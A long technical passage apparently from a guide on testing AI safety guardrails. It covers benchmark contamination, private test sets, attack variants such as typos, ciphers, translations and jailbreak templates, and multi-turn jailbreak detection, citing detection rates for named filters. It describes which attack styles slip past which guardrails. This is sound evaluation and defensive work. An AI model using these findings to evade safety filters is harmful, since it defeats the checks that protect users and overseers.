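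But any public dataset may already be in a guardrail's training data, so the safest approach is to write new prompts. Young tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small this gap is.

Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which differs greatly between the two sets. About 93% of the new prompts are harmful (135 of 145), compared with about 62% of the public ones (800 of 1,300). A filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, so it would appear to generalise badly even though it behaves identically on both. A filter that blocked everything would score 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one.

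A fairer comparison uses detection rates on harmful prompts alone. Young doesn't report these for each set, but we can estimate them from the published totals. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767. It labelled 33.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, which is 49. Those 49 could include anywhere from none to all ten of the new harmless prompts, so it caught 39 to 49 of the 135 new attacks, or 29% to 36%. The rest of the 767 were public attacks, so it caught 718 to 728 of those 800, or 90% to 91%.

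The same calculation for three other guardrails gives:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

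Qwen3Guard's large drop remains. But Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so nearly all of its apparent 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the new set having few harmless prompts.

The table also shows why the size of the gap is a poor way to choose a guardrail. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has the smallest gap in Young's comparison, but it catches only about half of the attacks in either set. On the new attacks it does about as well as the 3.3 version, which is far better on the public ones. It makes more sense to compare detection rates on the new attacks, along with false-positive rates on new harmless prompts. Ten harmless prompts are too few to compare false-positive rates, since a single mistake changes the rate by ten percentage points.

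The published counts of harmless prompts by source add up to 610, but the stated total is 510. The calculation above uses 510 because that total reproduces the published accuracies.

### Are the new attacks really attacks?

Some of the new prompts read as ordinary requests. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and in another a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died. A guardrail that lets these through has arguably done its job. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement similar to Fleiss') of 0.89, but consistent labels can still be stricter than the policies the guardrails were built to enforce. The study's author also wrote the new prompts, and acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

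These problems probably don't fully explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Even if 60 of the 135 new attacks were actually harmless and Qwen3Guard correctly allowed all of them, its detection rate on the other 75 would be 52% to 65%, still well below 90%.

The cause of the drop is less clear. The new prompts differ from many of the public ones in style as well as age. Many present a request as research or corporate security work and contain no obviously harmful words, whereas the JailbreakBench requests are mostly blunt. Young suggests that the guardrails may have trained on the public prompts but says the study can't prove it. Unfamiliar styles of attack could also produce the same result.

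A tester could separate these explanations by writing another new set that closely imitates the public prompts in subject, style and bluntness. If the guardrail does much worse on the imitations than on the originals, it has probably memorised the originals. If it does equally well on both and fails only on the subtler prompts, the cause is the difference in attack style.

### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items in a guardrail's training data. A developer with access to that data can check for it directly. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety filter whose developers did this before testing it on six public benchmarks. They searched the training data for every test item, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. The training data contained 899 of the 900 items in the test set of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark, and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial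 version, because both test sets had been included when the data was put together.

The scores on PL-Guard had looked excellent. The filter wrongly flagged only 1.0% of harmless texts and did no worse on the adversarial version than on the ordinary one. The developers attributed this to memorisation and discarded the results. On PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark with no exact overlap, the same filter wrongly flagged 35.7% of harmless prompts and caught fewer than 60% of harmful ones. (PolyGuardPrompts has problems of its own, including machine-translated text and doubtful labels, so memorisation needn't account for the whole difference.)

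When the overlap was small, the developers removed only the affected items from the benchmark. They dropped 149 of 1,000 items from a set on cyberbullying and 461 of 24,000 from a set of social media posts.

A search for exact copies misses reworded or translated prompts, so it can prove contamination but can't rule it out. Comparing embeddings, as for near-duplicates within a suite, would catch some of the rest. Checking the list of training sources by name also helps, since two datasets with different names may contain the same material.

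Outsiders can rarely do any of this. Baszta's developers compared their filter with several others, including Qwen3Guard, but could check only their own training data. Outside testers usually have to infer contamination from scores, which is risky. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on JailbreakBench's behaviours, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI built its detector to find prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's behaviours are plain harmful requests that contain none. In Fomin's tests, the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. It would therefore probably have scored zero on JailbreakBench's behaviours with or without memorisation.

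### Private test items

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep the test items secret. Gray Swan publishes safety results for AI models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Many of its attacks come from the company's public competitions. The tracker tests models and their safeguards, but the same approach works for a separate guardrail.

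Outsiders can't check a test set that is kept secret. Readers can tell that the mix of prompts changed in Young's comparison, and that some of the attacks looked harmless, only because the paper gives the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each set and prints some examples. They couldn't have learned either from the scores of 91.0% and 33.8% alone. A private set may also contain many near-copies or leave out whole languages without readers of the scores knowing.

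They therefore have to trust the tester. Gray Swan publishes its methods, a policy on independence and a way to report errors. It also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, as Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* shows. These sales are a reason to want outside checks, though they don't mean the rankings are biased.

Private items can also leak. To test a guardrail that runs on another company's servers, the tester has to send it the prompts, and that company may store them and later train on them. A contract can forbid this, though the tester would have trouble verifying that the company complied. Even if nothing leaks, a developer who sees the score after every change can gradually overfit to a set without reading it.

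A tester can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. The tester can publish the number of items in each cell of the coverage table, the agreement between annotators and the share of near-duplicates, which reveal little about individual prompts. The tester can also publish a hash of the whole set before testing, so that an auditor who later gets access can confirm that nobody has changed it.

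An independent auditor could then read a random sample of the items. If the auditor finds no wrong labels in a sample of 50, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the labels in the whole set are wrong. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the tester could leave out doubtful items. After replacing a set with a newer one, the tester can publish the old items that are safe to release, so that anyone can check the earlier results.

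## Testing variations of known attacks

New attacks take a lot of work to write, so testers also make variants of existing ones. Each variant rewords or re-encodes an original prompt, called a seed, while keeping its intent. If a guardrail catches the seed but misses a variant, it was probably relying on the seed's wording or format.

### Making the variants

The seeds should come from different cells of the coverage table, with only one from each group of near-copies. A seed that the guardrail already misses can stay in the suite, but it should be counted separately because its variants can't show a drop in detection.

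The tester then applies the same set of changes to every seed, usually paraphrases, typos, translations, encodings such as Morse code, and new framings such as a role play. A tester can also change the text around the prompt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents, like those a search tool supplies with a user's question. Input filters changed their verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and about 72% of those changes were for the worse.

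It helps to include one change that shouldn't matter, such as an extra space. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used this kind of placebo in a test of 19 tool-call checks. The placebo changed 12.7% of the verdicts from one of them, the open model gpt-oss-120b. Rewording the user's request in English changed 12.4% to 14.9%, so nearly all of the changes seen after rewording were noise. Without the placebo, a tester might have concluded that rewording affects one verdict in eight.

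### Checking the intent

If a paraphrasing program makes 10% of the attack variants harmless but the test still counts them as attacks, the measured detection rate will be too low. A filter that catches 95% of real attacks and correctly allows the harmless variants would score 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%, almost ten points below its true rate.

Such accidents are common. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes about 560,000 tests of this general type on three language models, warns that even a misspelling can change the meaning. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a benchmark with 6,406 variants of 720 seeds. Another 74 translations into less common languages failed its quality check after five attempts each.

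Studies vary a lot in how well they check that rewritten prompts keep their meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used one small language model both to write the paraphrases and to judge whether they kept the meaning. Demirkiran and Ernstberger were more careful. They used a program to confirm that names, dates and amounts were unchanged, and two models from different companies to judge whether the task was the same. A person then read all 580 versions in the original plan and repaired one. The team later added Swahili and Amharic, which none of them reads, so for those languages they relied on the two judges and on translating the text back into English.

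### Checking that the attack still works

A variant can keep the original attack's intent and still be useless to an attacker if the target model doesn't understand it or answers badly. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as maths, so that they could mark the answers obtained by jailbreaks. All eight jailbreaks got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A tester can likewise encode harmless questions with known answers in the same way as the attacks and check whether the target model answers correctly.

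How much capability a jailbreak costs the target model depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that more capable models lost less. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost very little under nearly all of the jailbreaks. The tester therefore has to repeat the check whenever the target model changes.

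Waibl and colleagues deliberately skip this check, arguing that a filter should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not it works on a particular model. That makes sense for a public benchmark, since the filters' customers use many target models. A company testing its own system can run the check, keep the variants that fail it, and report the detection rate with and without them.

### Scoring by seed

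The simplest score is the share of all variants that the guardrail catches. But an attacker needs only one variant to get through, so the tester should also count the known attacks for which the guardrail catches every variant.

The two scores can be far apart. If a filter catches 92% of variants and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten variants of a seed is

0.92¹⁰ = 0.43.

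With 20 variants per seed, the figure would be 19%, so per-seed scores are comparable only between tests that use the same number of variants per seed.

Misses are rarely independent, though. At the other extreme, a filter might miss every variant of 8% of the seeds and none of the others, scoring 92% both by variant and by seed. If the results for variants of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, the score by seed is about 79% under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model that gives each seed its own catch rate. An overall score of 92% is compatible with all three cases, so the tester has to count the seeds whose variants were all caught.

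### The 2025 study of fifteen guardrails

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested 13 guardrails and two versions of a general-purpose Mistral model prompted to act as guardrails. It used 100 plainly harmful requests from the public SimpleSafetyTests set as seeds and 100 harmless prompts as a control.

They applied five kinds of typo, six ways of disguising keywords and three simple ciphers. They also wrote a veiled version of each harmful request by hand, using euphemism or metaphor, because automatic methods often changed the meaning. Here is the share of harmful requests that four of the guardrails missed in at least one version:

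| Guardrail | Original | Typos | Disguised keywords | Ciphers | Veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1% | 5% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1% | 20% | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3% | 47% | 64% | 100% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28% | 48% | 64% | 100% | 49% |

MD-Judge had the largest increases of all fifteen models, at 44 points under typos and 61 points under disguised keywords. The four Granite Guardian models were the most robust on harmful prompts.

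Llama Guard 3 8B also tended to miss the same requests under different kinds of typo. It missed between 6% and 13% of requests under each kind, 9.4% on average. If these misses had been independent, about 39% of the requests would have got through in at least one version. The actual figure was 20%.

### The same changes on harmless prompts

Granite Guardian's results look much less impressive once the harmless prompts are included:

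| Change | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B: detection rate | False-positive rate | Llama Guard 3 8B: detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Spaces between letters | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Mistyped letters | 99% | 27% | 87% | 2% |
| Missing vowels | 100% | 49% | 78% | 2% |
| Look-alike characters | 100% | 92% | 90% | 21% |
| Character codes | 100% | 100% | 29% | 48% |
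| Morse code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Granite Guardian handled the extra spaces very well, but with look-alike characters it flagged nearly everything, harmful or not. It flagged every prompt in character codes and none in Morse code, presumably because it couldn't decode either. Llama Guard did worse than chance on character codes, flagging a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

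Some of these false alarms may be tolerable, since few honest users write in character codes and a company could decide to block all such prompts. But many people make typos, so blocking a quarter of the harmless prompts that contain them would be a serious problem. The veiled requests had no harmless control, so it is unclear how much of Granite Guardian's good result on them comes from telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

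These guardrails date from 2023 and 2024, but newer tests show the same weakness. When Waibl and colleagues tested harmless requests written in jailbreak form, the median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks in the tests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

Whether these are errors depends on the policy. Waibl and colleagues label a harmless question in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless because they want to measure whether filters recognise harmful intent. A company might instead want to block any order to ignore the rules, whatever question comes with it. It should then label those prompts as ones to block, and keep other unusual formats, such as role play, in the harmless control.

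### Templates and memorised wording

Bassani and Sanchez also put their requests into 84 jailbreak templates that users had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting prompts, but each of the 100 requests got past it in at least one template. Misses scattered at random would produce these two figures, but so would about eight templates that get any request past the guardrail. The two patterns need different fixes, so scoring by template as well as by seed request is useful.

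Rewording a template can show whether a guardrail has memorised it. One well-known jailbreak hides a request inside several layers of fiction. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of the harmful requests in this form, but three of them also flagged at least 92% of harmless requests in each version of it. When Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the template but kept its logic, the share of harmful requests that got through in at least one version rose to between 29% and 98%, depending on the model.

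They suspect that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models had seen the original, or something like it, in training. This is quite plausible for Granite Guardian, given all its false alarms. The evidence is weaker for ShieldGemma, which raised no false alarms on the original template. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate also rose from 15% to 68%, so the new wording may just be a stronger attack.

In the study's most quoted result, a single added token fooled the guardrails 44.5% of the time on average. This adaptive attack found the token by searching against the guardrail itself, so the figure is weak evidence of how guardrails handle ordinary variation.

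### Rewording and translation

Studies disagree about how much plain rewording matters. Pinneri and Louizos reworded AI answers and gave them to six guardrails from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. When a guardrail had been confident that the original answer was unsafe, at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the answers. When it had been confident that the answer was safe, the figure was below 1%. (The first group may have been very small, since several of the percentages are round numbers like 50% and 75%.)

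Demirkiran and Ernstberger found much smaller effects. They reworded the user's request to an agent but left the agent's proposed tool call unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same. Across six styles of English rewording, every general-purpose model changed its verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than under the placebo.

The difference is at least partly due to the methods. Pinneri and Louizos changed the text that the guardrail judged, and counted an answer if any of its paraphrases reversed the verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the background to the decision, and counted each verdict separately. They also tested newer models.

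Translation had a larger effect than rewording. ShieldAgent, a guardrail built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo. The detection rate of Nemotron Nano 9B, a small Nvidia model, was only 54% in English and fell by 7.4 points in Amharic. Detection did not fall for open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters, but some of them blocked harmless actions more often, by up to 5 points. An English-only test would have missed both problems.

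Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts in any of the five languages. It also gave the same verdicts when the user's request was missing, so it was evidently deciding from the rest of the record. That approach works for this test, but the test doesn't show how the model would handle a case where the user's request determines whether an action is safe.

A filter can be consistent but useless, for example if it allows everything. Pinneri and Louizos found a mild form of this problem when they trained guardrails to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. Using the average score as the target made verdicts more stable, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark. A more cautious target avoided most of the problem.

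### How much information the variants carry

Twenty variants of one seed tell the tester much less than 20 unrelated attacks would. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of prompts, m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ is the correlation between results for variants of the same seed. If ρ is 0, the variants are as good as unrelated prompts. If it is 1, each seed counts once.

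With 100 seeds, 20 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is

2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 2,000 / 10.5 ≈ 190.

For a detection rate of 92%, the 95% margin of error is then about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 2,000 independent prompts. Adding variants hardly helps, because with 100 seeds and this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed 200. Adding seeds helps more, since 2,000 prompts made from 400 seeds with five variants each would have an effective sample size of about 667.

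The 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value will depend on the filter and the changes. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyses results for 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Grouping the translations of each question made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models judged the same item ten times. The correlation for light edits such as typos may be closer to this second range.

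The tester can measure the correlation from the results or use Miller's method, which calculates the standard error directly from the grouped scores. Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation and shouldn't be used in formulas that require an actual count. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) says that even the grouped standard errors can be misleading when there are few seeds, and recommends a Bayesian model instead.

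Testers can also easily group cases by the wrong thing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's 1,220 test cases came from 589 agent runs but only 58 user requests. They grouped by run when calculating their margins of error, and acknowledge that the margins are probably too narrow because the translations vary by request. When one request was in Turkish, a guardrail called TS-Guard blocked 92% of actions, up from 12%. That request accounts for nearly a fifth of all the verdicts that TS-Guard changed in Turkish.

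### What variation cannot add

Variants stay close to the original attacks. Rewording an employee's request for a colleague's private data, for example, will never produce an email with hidden instructions. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025), which studied prompts with the same meaning but different structures, similarly notes that even if models handled all of these prompts equally well, attacks built on entirely different instructions would remain.

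A guardrail can give stable results and still fail on new attacks. Young ran Qwen3Guard-8B with seven different templates for its own instructions, and its accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, but it caught only about a third of Young's new attacks. Young took the stable accuracy as a sign that the guardrail had learned general concepts of safety. The low catch rate is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, although the templates varied only the guardrail's instructions and not the attacks.

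The program that writes the variants can also distort the score. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts and beat the other filters by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues doubted the result because a modified Mistral model had generated some of those prompts. After they had a different model paraphrase the 380 generated prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much. They think the generator leaves regularities in its text that a related model can detect. This is one filter in one run, but a guardrail trained on thousands of texts from the same program would be much more likely to learn those regularities.

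Training on paraphrases seems to carry this risk. Pinneri and Louizos used it to cut the average rate of reversed verdicts by 45% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 67% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B. They then tested styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk. Both guardrails became more stable on answers they had confidently called unsafe, but less stable on those they had confidently called safe. For Granite Guardian, the reversal rate on answers it had confidently called safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The paper says the gains generalise to new styles, but that is true of only some of these figures.

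A developer who uses a rewriting program to make training data should also test the guardrail on variants from a different program and on variants written by people. If all three sets of variants come from the same seed attacks and pass the same intent checks, a much higher detection rate on the training program's variants suggests that the guardrail has learned that program's style.

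## Testing whole conversations and agent runs

The tests described so far give a guardrail one input and check one decision, but many attacks take several steps. A user may lead a chatbot towards a forbidden answer over a dozen messages, or an agent may read a poisoned web page early in a task and send out a private file much later. When a guardrail blocks a step in a conversation or run, it changes everything that would have come after, which is a problem that single-prompt tests don't have.

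### Harm that builds up

A filter that reads one message at a time can miss an attack in which no single message is harmful, like the fraudster's requests described earlier. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this failure using two filters. One gives each turn (a user's message and the answer) a score g from that turn alone. The other also reads the earlier turns and gives a score G. Risk has accumulated if the conversation as a whole breaks the policy and

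max g < τ, but max G ≥ θ,

where each maximum is over all the turns, and τ and θ are the two thresholds. The definition is useful for showing what the second filter adds, but it leaves out harmful conversations that both filters miss. A tester should therefore choose and label conversations by their harm alone, and only then run the filters.

Multi-turn attacks come in several types. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, describe some that start on a harmless topic and drift towards harm over 6 to 34 turns, and others that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. Some users repeat a refused request from new angles until the model complies. Others send one hostile message late in a long, otherwise harmless conversation. A filter that reads single messages may catch that message,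 but one that averages over the conversation may miss it because the harmless messages outweigh it. A suite therefore needs both slow and sudden attacks.

### What the filter reads

A filter can read the latest message, a window of recent turns, or the whole conversation. Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, compared several filters on 5,856 attack conversations and 8,182 harmless ones:

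| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three checks | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, any of three checks | 47.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Zscaler's detector, up to 24 turns | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The Llama model in the first row scored low with a four-turn window and hardly better with the whole conversation, at a similar false-positive rate. A filter's ability to use the extra text therefore seems to matter more than access to it. The Zscaler detector had trained on 98,626 conversations, many with the same types of attack. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared their opening or closing messages with the training data, but some sources, such as WildChat, supplied harmless conversations to both sets. The 92.1% may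 therefore somewhat overstate the detector's performance.

Letting a filter read earlier turns can make it worse. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, set each filter's threshold so that it halted 5% of harmless conversations. In one dataset, 22.6% of attacks got a harmful answer past the smallest Llama Guard 3 model when it read only the latest turn, and 60.6% did when it also read the earlier turns. Including earlier turns hurt performance in all four datasets with a simulated attacker and made little difference in the two with human attackers. Testers should run a filter both ways before assuming that more context helps.

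### When the filter catches the attack

A filter that flags a conversation after the user has received the harmful answer has failed, even if the final verdict is correct. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measure timing with the detection lead,

lead = c − t,

where c is the turn at which the target model first complies and t is the turn of the first alarm. At a lead of zero, the filter blocks the very message that would have drawn the harmful answer. A negative lead is too late.

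Five guardrails that judged each turn separately had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89 turns. SafeDream, which adds up evidence across turns, averaged between 1.06 and 1.20. Part of its method is a running total,

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ),

where Λₜ measures how risky turn t looks and κ is the average for harmless conversations. If every turn of an attack exceeds that average by 0.8 and the alarm level is 3, the alarm goes off at turn four, although no single turn looks very suspicious.

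The comparison favours SafeDream because Yan and colleagues trained and tested it on parts of the same benchmarks, while the guardrails were general-purpose filters. The lead also depends on the target model, since a more resistant model would comply later and lengthen the lead even if the filter were no better.

Another measure of timing is the average fraction of the conversation that passes before a correct alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calculates it only over the attacks that the filter catches. A filter that catches a few obvious attacks immediately and misses the others would look very fast, so the detection rate should be reported with this measure.

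### How false alarms add up

A false-positive rate of 0.5% per turn sounds low. But a conversation of 20 turns gives the filter 20 chances to interrupt, and if its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless conversations that it interrupts is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

At the same rate, it would interrupt 63% of agent runs with 200 steps. To interrupt only 1% of 20-turn conversations, it would need a rate of about 0.05% per turn.

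In practice, false alarms cluster in certain conversations. A nurse asking about overdoses may set off the filter six times in one conversation, while most users never do. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of turns, the share of 20-turn conversations it interrupts could be anything from 0.5%, if it flags every turn of a few conversations, to 10%, if it never flags the same conversation twice. The tester should therefore count interrupted conversations directly.

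The same arithmetic can inflate the detection rate. A filter that flags 10% of turns at random will flag 88% of 20-turn attacks. It will also flag 88% of harmless 20-turn conversations, but only 19% of two-turn ones, so it will seem to work if the harmless conversations in the suite are shorter than the attacks. Mishra and colleagues found a similar flaw in the public set CoSafe when they used it to test whether filters can tell gradual attacks from direct ones. Every gradual attack in the set has three user messages and every direct attack has one, so counting messages is enough to get a perfect score.

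A threshold chosen for single decisions can fail badly when the filter applies it at every turn. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) set thresholds on complete prompts, then replayed 896 conversations and counted each as blocked if any turn was flagged. One classifier blocked every conversation, harmful or not. Another blocked 51.2% of the harmless conversations when it scored each message alone and 22.0% when it also read the earlier messages. Its miss rate also fell, from 6.3% to 4.2%.

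It is better to choose the threshold on whole conversations. Schirmer and colleagues run the filter on n harmless conversations and accept a threshold that interrupts k of them only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate they will tolerate. With 199 conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may interrupt at most nine. The rate on similar new conversations will then average at most 5%. But this can't make up for a weak filter. In a test on conversations between human red-teamers and a model, Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms within the limit, yet Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

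Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to missed attacks. To stop at least 90% of attacks in time, they take 60 stored attacks and pick the least strict threshold that stops 55 of them. The guarantee holds only if new attacks come from the same mix as the stored ones. When they set the threshold on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the 90% rate held in most cases but not all.

### Recorded conversations

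Recordings show how real people change the subject and react to refusals, but they become unreliable once the new filter responds differently from the recorded system. Suppose a recorded attack gets a harmful answer on its eighth and last turn, but the new filter blocks turn three. The attacker based turn four on the answer to turn three, so turns four to eight would not have happened as recorded. The attacker might have given up, reworded the message or started a new conversation.

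A tester can still use the recording up to the first block, but should ignore any later flags because they concern messages that nobody would have sent. Counting the blocked conversation as a success gives the filter's best-case result, which is accurate only if the attacker would have stopped trying. A miss is firmer evidence, because if the new filter lets all eight turns pass and the target model hasn't changed, the recorded attack would probably have worked.

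When the new filter allows a message that the old one blocked, the tester has to generate the missing answer, as in any replay.

### Scripted dialogues

A scripted dialogue fixes the user's messages in advance, and the target model answers them live. This supplies the missing answers, but the user's fifth message may no longer fit the model's answer to the fourth.

Testers can control the length and subject of a conversation by scripting it. Mishra and colleagues wrote attack and harmless conversations on matching topics, each with eight user messages, which removes the shortcut in CoSafe. A later version rewords the scripts but still uses only 139 templates. On that version, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and a general-purpose judge all had an area under the ROC curve of about 1.

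Mishra and colleagues also tested filters on 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user messages. Llama Guard 3's area under the curve fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's was 0.997. Qwen3Guard's high score is less informative than Llama Guard 3's low one because the attacks came from CoSafe and the harmless conversations from another public collection, ShareGPT, so a filter might score well by recognising the source. Llama Guard 3's low score shows that a near-perfect result on scripts can mean little.

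### A simulated attacker

A simulated attacker is a language model that receives a harmful goal and reads each answer before writing its next message. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs 13 attack strategies and 10 topics. They used two attacker-target pairs, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI's GPT family. They also had a Gemini model answer attack messages written by human red-teamers.

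Here is the share of attacks that got a harmful answer past each filter, with every threshold set to halt 5% of harmless conversations:

| Filter | Simulated attacker (GPT) | Simulated attacker (Gemini) | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 5.8% | 23.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 11.1% | 35.1% | 31.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 18.8% | 9.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, latest turn only | 22.1% | 22.6% | 40.7% |
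| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 45.7% | 51.4% | 41.9% |

The HarmBench classifier was the best of the five against the Gemini attacker and the worst against people. A developer who had tested with only one attacker could easily have picked the wrong filter. (The percentages imply only about 86 human attacks, so small differences in the last column mean little.)

Harmless simulated conversations may also be too easy to classify. When Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a filter, it halted none of the harmless conversations in the simulated datasets but 13% to 14% of real conversations from WildChat. False-positive rates should therefore come from real conversations wherever possible.

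This attacker replied to the target model but never to a filter, because Zhang and colleagues generated the conversations first and then ran every filter on them. To see what happens after a block, the tester has to put the filter into the live conversation. *TRACE* does this with a version of Llama Guard 3 prompted to consider where the conversation is heading. If the filter flags an answer, a standard refusal replaces it and the conversation continues. The tester then has to decide how many turns the attacker gets and whether it may start again. Because each filter is now tested on different conversations, a fair comparison also requires several runs per goal.

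### Results by guardrail and type of attack

The 2025 *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison of guardrails on both fixed and responsive attacks. It divides jailbreaks into five categories. In manual attacks, people write the prompts; in optimisation-based attacks, a program searches for text that works; and in generation-based attacks, a language model writes the prompts. Implicit attacks disguise the request, for instance by splitting it up or translating it into a less common language. Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation.

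For the multi-turn category, Wang and colleagues used 600 fixed prompts from a method called ActorAttack. They also ran X-Teaming, in which several language models plan an attack and revise it as the conversation goes on, with 100 harmful goals. These are the attack success rates against Llama 3 8B, averaged where a category has two methods:

| Guardrail | Manual | Optimisation | Generation | Implicit | ActorAttack | X-Teaming |
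|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 7.5% | 31.0% | 7.2% | 22.7% | 91% |
| Prompt Guard | 0.0% | 1.0% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 22.5% | 91% |
| Llama Guard, on answers | 6.1% | 5.5% | 27.0% | 6.6% | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 15.0% | 96% |
| WildGuard, on answers | 2.0% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 14.8% | 95% |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 14.3% | 92% |
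| GuardReasoner, on answers | 2.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% | 10.7% | 95% |
| GradientCuff | 1.6% | 4.0% | 21.5% | 2.3% | 11.8% | 64% |

GuardReasoner, a filter that writes out its reasoning before deciding, had the lowest average over all nine methods when it checked prompts, at 13.5%. X-Teaming accounts for about three quarters of that figure. The average over the other eight methods was below 4%, so a suite without X-Teaming would have made GuardReasoner look excellent.

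Only GradientCuff, which uses the target model's internal calculations, clearly reduced X-Teaming's success. It also flagged 8.3% of ordinary instructions, the highest rate of any guardrail compared.

Wang and colleagues conclude that guardrails working at the level of the whole session are easy to bypass with advanced multi-turn attacks. The three filters they count as session-level, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, did fail when used to check answers. But the paper in places describes these filters as reading the prompt and the answer together, which is less than a whole conversation, so a filter built to follow a long exchange might do better.

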